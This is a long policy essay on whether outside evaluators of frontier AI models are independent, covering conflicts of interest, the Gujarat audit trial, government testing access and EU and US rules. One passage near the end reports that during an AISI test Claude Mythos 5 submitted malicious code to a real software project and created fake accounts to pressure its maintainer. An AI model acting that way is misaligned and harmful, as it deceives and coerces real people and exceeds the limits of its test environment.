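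This record is good evidence that the companies can't dictate findings, but weaker evidence against a milder bias. In every published review of an Anthropic risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low enough for the company's main conclusion to stand. An independent reviewer would be expected to agree if the risk really was low, but so would a reviewer slightly biased toward the company, who could publish many criticisms while avoiding the one conclusion that would stop a launch. The record will become more informative when an evaluator thinks a finished model is too dangerous to release.

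The sceptics' strongest point seems to be that a developer can revoke an evaluator's access. The funding objection seems weaker, because money from Anthropic's investors reaches METR through two other organisations, and METR has raised far more than $10 million elsewhere. The objection about personal ties could be tested at little cost. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would give outsiders better evidence than METR's word or a critic's suspicion.

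AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former company employees are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true and explain why the conflicts of interest exist, but neither removes them.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best experimental evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports on a two-year trial with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution and report the results to the regulator.

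The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the existing system, and the rest had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

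Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

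Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, which changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. The improvement therefore did not require finding more honest auditors.

The trial's general lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, because AI companies also choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. But nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors evidently did, so there may be much less dishonesty to remove. The trial also introduced its main changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, or whether removing the fee, as METR has done, achieves much while the company still chooses the evaluator.

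Pollution is also easier to measure. A second engineer can put an instrument in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. A second AI team could rerun a benchmark, but some estimates are less certain. METR's estimate of research acceleration at Anthropic, for example, had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Two honest teams could disagree about such an estimate, and an evaluator whose pay depended on matching the second team might report what it expected that team to report.

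Gujarat's plants had reason to cut emissions because the state regulator could punish them for what an honest auditor reported. More truthful AI evaluations might not make models safer if the company could ignore them. The trial's finding about honest reports is therefore more relevant to AI than its finding about emissions.

Random assignment also works better when there are many evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do broadly the same job. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and few organisations can assess a model's knowledge of virology or its tendency to scheme. If only two evaluators are available and one has a conflict of interest, choosing between them at random does little to ensure independence.

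Repeat checks seem the easiest part to copy. A company could give a second evaluator the same access and have it repeat a random tenth of the first evaluator's tests, without telling the first which ones. This would work for dangerous-capability tests with clear scores, and it would reveal both careless and biased work. It would add little to a review that depends on judgment, where several independent opinions would be more useful.

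### What standards can do now

Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. Readers can see the evaluator's answers in a checklist.

Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in the details. The checklist covers evaluation staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time, but not those with a job there that ended last month, a completed consulting contract or a pending offer. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also does not prohibit control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in April 2025.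 If Anthropic still has its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and such a stake would be more likely to bias a report against OpenAI than in its favour.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years and any current job discussions, and could extend the rule on control to competitors. Not every tie would have to disqualify someone. Heart specialists' associations in the United States let guideline panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator who recently worked at a company could likewise explain the company's systems to colleagues but leave the grading to them.

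Bak-Coleman's criticism that AEF-1 can't deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on evaluators is harder to answer. Evaluators wrote the standard for evaluators, and they can't guarantee that a company will invite them back.

Independence also affects how much confidence a report can justify. Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels. According to a summary by the security blog RockCyber, level 1 should be the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, while levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If reports were labelled with these levels, readers would know that a level 1 report still relies heavily on the company's honesty, which they now have to work out from footnotes and appendices. The label would not make the evaluator less biased.

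Publication rights are mostly set by contract, so companies could strengthen them immediately. A good clause would let the evaluator publish its conclusions without approval, list the permitted reasons for redactions, and make each redaction expire unless the company renewed it. It would also have to let someone other than the company settle disputes. OpenAI's pilot has a procedure for resolving disputes, and the value of that procedure will depend on who makes the final decision.

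### Pooled money, assigned evaluators and guaranteed access

A pooled fund would collect money from several companies, or from governments, and pay evaluators regardless of their findings. No single company could then cut off an evaluator's income. The fund would still need protection from its contributors acting together, since they might all prefer lenient evaluators. A compulsory contribution based on revenue or computing power would be safer than a voluntary one that companies could withdraw after a bad year.

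Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes trusted institutions for AI modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of steam boiler inspection. It calls for countries to create them before the first disaster. Funding would help build these institutions, because few organisations can now do this work. But a fund that pays evaluators and still lets companies choose them would solve only half the problem, as the example of the five honest teams shows.

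The body that managed the fund could also assign the evaluators. With so few qualified teams, it would probably have to match them by expertise, exclude those with conflicts of interest, and use a lottery only if several remained. Companies could reasonably object to a team with poor security or close ties to a competitor. But they should have to give reasons, and the number of objections should be limited, because otherwise they would soon be choosing their own evaluators again by rejecting the others.

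Another proposal is to separate the people who design a test from those who run it. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that companies hand their internal tests to independent organisations, which would keep the questions private and publish the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because they value a strong safety rating.

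This would make scores easier to compare and harder for a company to present selectively, but it would help less with the release decision. A tester can obtain a car once it is on sale, and buyers can wait for the rating, but an evaluator of an unreleased model can examine only what the company provides. Customers may also care less about whether a model can help make a biological weapon than about their own safety in a crash, so a good rating could bring the company little extra business.

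Guaranteed access would address the dependence that METR, Accenture and the government institutes share. An evaluator with a legal right to return next year would have less reason to soften this year's report. In its comments on draft European rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomes provisions that could allow evaluations to include access to model weights, the infrastructure hosting a model and everything available to the company's own employees. It argues that legal certainty on these points would reduce the risk of long court battles over access.

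Companies could voluntarily promise evaluators some continued access. A three-year contract that the company could end early only for a serious breach, such as a leak, would be much better than a separate invitation for each assessment. But the company would still decide whether to renew the contract when it expired, so only a law can give an evaluator access that the company has no power to withdraw.

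## What do governments test and what does the law require?

Government evaluators can draw on classified knowledge and public money, but in most countries they can test unreleased models only if the companies agree. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise outside tests, with some exceptions. Illinois will require audits, while California and New York require disclosure. None of these jurisdictions requires a company to get an outside evaluator's approval before releasing a model.

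### What government evaluators have and lack

To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, a tester has to know how the weapons are made, which governments keep secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 the two announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built on a list of warning signs that the agency supplied and that no private evaluator could have written.

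Secret knowledge helps in testing for cyberattack capabilities too, because an intelligence agency knows much more than a nonprofit about how well real targets defend themselves. But outsiders can't check a classified test, so the public has to trust the agency as well as the company.

Government evaluators have public funding, so they don't need to charge fees, and that funding can pay for a lot of expertise. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

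AISI has no legal right to access a model. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it said AISI was "not a regulator". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no such right either. China is a partial exception, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer a chatbot to the public. Those assessments mostly concern political content and other forbidden speech, not the dangers that release frameworks cover.

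### The testing agreements

CAISI gets access to models under memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The memoranda cover access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" and joint research on how to test models and reduce the risks. Britain's arrangement began with promises that companies made at its AI summit in November 2023. The government later signed broader memoranda with individual companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July.

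The two institutes used these agreements to test models jointly in late 2024, starting with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. When a company is keen to cooperate, these agreements can work very well, as they did with ChatGPT agent. But the access promised before release can vary widely, and AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

A third route opened on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains how it works:

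1. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) develop classified benchmarks of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

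The order's longest window, 30 calendar days, contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about as long as the shortest window that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It would still give evaluators much more time than the few days they often get. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House cut the window from the first draft's 90 days after postponing the signing over worries about American competitiveness.

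The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Representative Don Beyer, co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for still letting companies release powerful models, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will count as covered, and nobody outside government can comment on the standard. In September, a coalition of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write laws on the same subject. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a company could train on them,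 but it is much harder to see why they should hide the rules for who reviews what, and when.

The framework may not be fully voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray expects that companies that stay out may face informal pressure, and that a voluntary framework tends to become an expected standard once most companies join. There were signs of this within weeks. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

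### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, AISI lost access to new American models for about a month, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

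On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI reportedly had no early access to these models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

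A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A short head start for defenders makes some sense when a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, but it is a weaker reason to keep the model from AISI's testers, who would have been looking for weaknesses in the model and its safeguards.

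The US reversed course on 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Access seems to have resumed, since AISI has reported testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

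Most of this story comes from unnamed officials, and the accounts differ on whether the White House gave an order. Butcher writes that it "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Politico and Reuters describe a request. The difference may not have mattered much, because Anthropic appears to have complied and neither company broke British law by leaving AISI out.

The episode was a fair test of voluntary access, which failed. Despite years of cooperation, signed memoranda and a close alliance, AISI did not get one of these models in time, and none of the launches waited for it. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, AISI could test the public version with its filters on, but it could not buy Mythos 5.1. METR, an American nonprofit, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

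British access therefore depends on the consent of both the companies and the American government. A British law could compel the companies, at least as a condition of selling in Britain, but not the American government. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British launch.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them choose whether to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a more specific commitment. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way.

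Under the Code, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory is exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

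Both exceptions are reasonable but open to abuse. The first saves evaluators from repeating their work on every small update, but the company decides whether a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which is often the question an outsider should answer. The second matters because so few organisations can do these tests. While the shortage lasts, a company could meet its obligations by looking for an evaluator and failing to find one.

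The company chooses the evaluator, but it has to explain its choice to the European Commission's AI Office, or explain why it used none, so the regulator can at least question the decision. The Code is also rather vague about how good the test must be. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

A bad result does not automatically stop a release. Signatories promise not to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable, but they make that judgment themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers mostly apply once a model is on the European market, but they come closer than anything in American law to giving an outside evaluator's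 findings legal force.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

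The law requires only that the answer be made public, so a company could lawfully say, as xAI did in a 2025 survey, that third-party evaluators had no involvement before release.

The law does require a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promised unconditionally to have outsiders test every new model and then skipped the tests, the state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. The promises companies have actually made, such as the heavily qualified ones in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, give the attorney general little basis for seeking a fine. OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, and a court would probably look at that document instead.

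New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered.

The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's. Under the prohibition, outside evaluators' findings would have become evidence in any dispute over whether a risk was unreasonable, though it would not have required outside evaluation.

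Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's SB 1047 would have required similar annual audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The Illinois duty requires a yearly audit of the developer, not of each new model. The developer will presumably hire its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits. A yearly audit is a sensible way to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but a poor way to find out whether its next model is dangerous, because it may launch several models between audits.

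### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, during the dispute over British access, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments include external reviews but create no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

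That was fair in September, but the Accord has since become more specific. On 3 December, the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

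A deadline makes it easy to see whether a company has kept its promise. This deadline left 19 working days, fewer than the EU's Code suggests for a public search, though the companies had known since September that audits were coming. A company in a hurry will probably choose a firm it already knows. Because the Accord has each company hire its own auditor, it does nothing about the bias that comes from that choice.

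The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The testing promise adds almost nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic, since their own policies already provide for outside tests on much the same condition.

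| Rule or pledge | What it calls for | Who chooses the outsider | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside tests, with two exceptions | Company, which explains its choice to the AI Office | Not automatically; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of how the company used third parties | Company | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports | Company | No |
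| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit of the developer | Presumably the company | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government tests of cyber abilities | The government does the tests | Not legally, though officials can ask |
| White House Accord | External auditors, hired by 31 December 2026 | Company | No |
| Paris Call | Outside tests "where appropriate" | Company | No |

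### Should release depend on an outside evaluation?

Congress has moved towards federal oversight of AI models. A House draft in June 2026 paired twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

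By early December there were three bills that would let the government block a release without overriding stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who evaluates | How it could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
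| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The best argument for such a law is that a late start would delay the launch instead of shortening the evaluation. At present, if a company hands over a model five days before launch, the launch goes ahead and the evaluator does what it can in the time available. If the company could not launch until the evaluation was finished, it would have a strong reason to send the right checkpoint early, answer questions promptly and provide the helpful-only version when first asked.

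A law would also bind competitors. Anthropic's reason for not restraining itself alone would be much weaker if every American developer had to wait for the same tests, though it would still apply to China.

The most practical objection is limited evaluator capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five new models in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. At 20 business days each, a single team would need 100 business days, or about five months, to evaluate them. Several teams could work in parallel, and the EU's exception for similarly safe models would reduce the number of evaluations. But a law passed before enough evaluators exist would cause long queues or rushed approvals.

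Running more tests also increases the chance that one goes wrong. AISI (2026) reported in October that, during its July exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm and has since tightened its isolation and monitoring. A law that led to more such exercises would also need to set security standards for the testers.

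Under a licensing system, an official would also have to decide what counts as passing, including in close cases where experts with the same evidence disagree, and would face pressure from both sides. This is a good argument against making release depend on a particular score, but a weak one against requiring that the test take place and that a regulator see the result before launch.

Governments can also misuse the power. The White House asked for AISI's access to be held back so that the US could secure its own systems first, not because anyone had found the models unsafe. An administration that could withhold licences might also do so for reasons other than safety, such as helping a favoured company or putting pressure on an ally. If the benchmarks were classified, nobody could show that it had. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licences in effect formalise the administration's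 current approach. If they are right, a law might restrain officials as much as companies, provided that it required officials to apply published criteria, meet a deadline and explain any refusal.

A rule that covers only release would miss dangers from models used inside the company, and might even encourage a developer to keep its best model for its own staff. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would require tests before internal deployment. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Of the three, it best addresses evaluators' current concerns, but it is also the most intrusive.

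Requiring a finished evaluation, with the findings sent to a regulator that can block a release in an extreme case, seems easier to defend than requiring a licence for every model. It would have ensured that somebody properly evaluated each of September's models without making an official certify that they were safe. Such a rule would still be slow to take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would take effect in July 2028, after the first year of Illinois's audits had begun.
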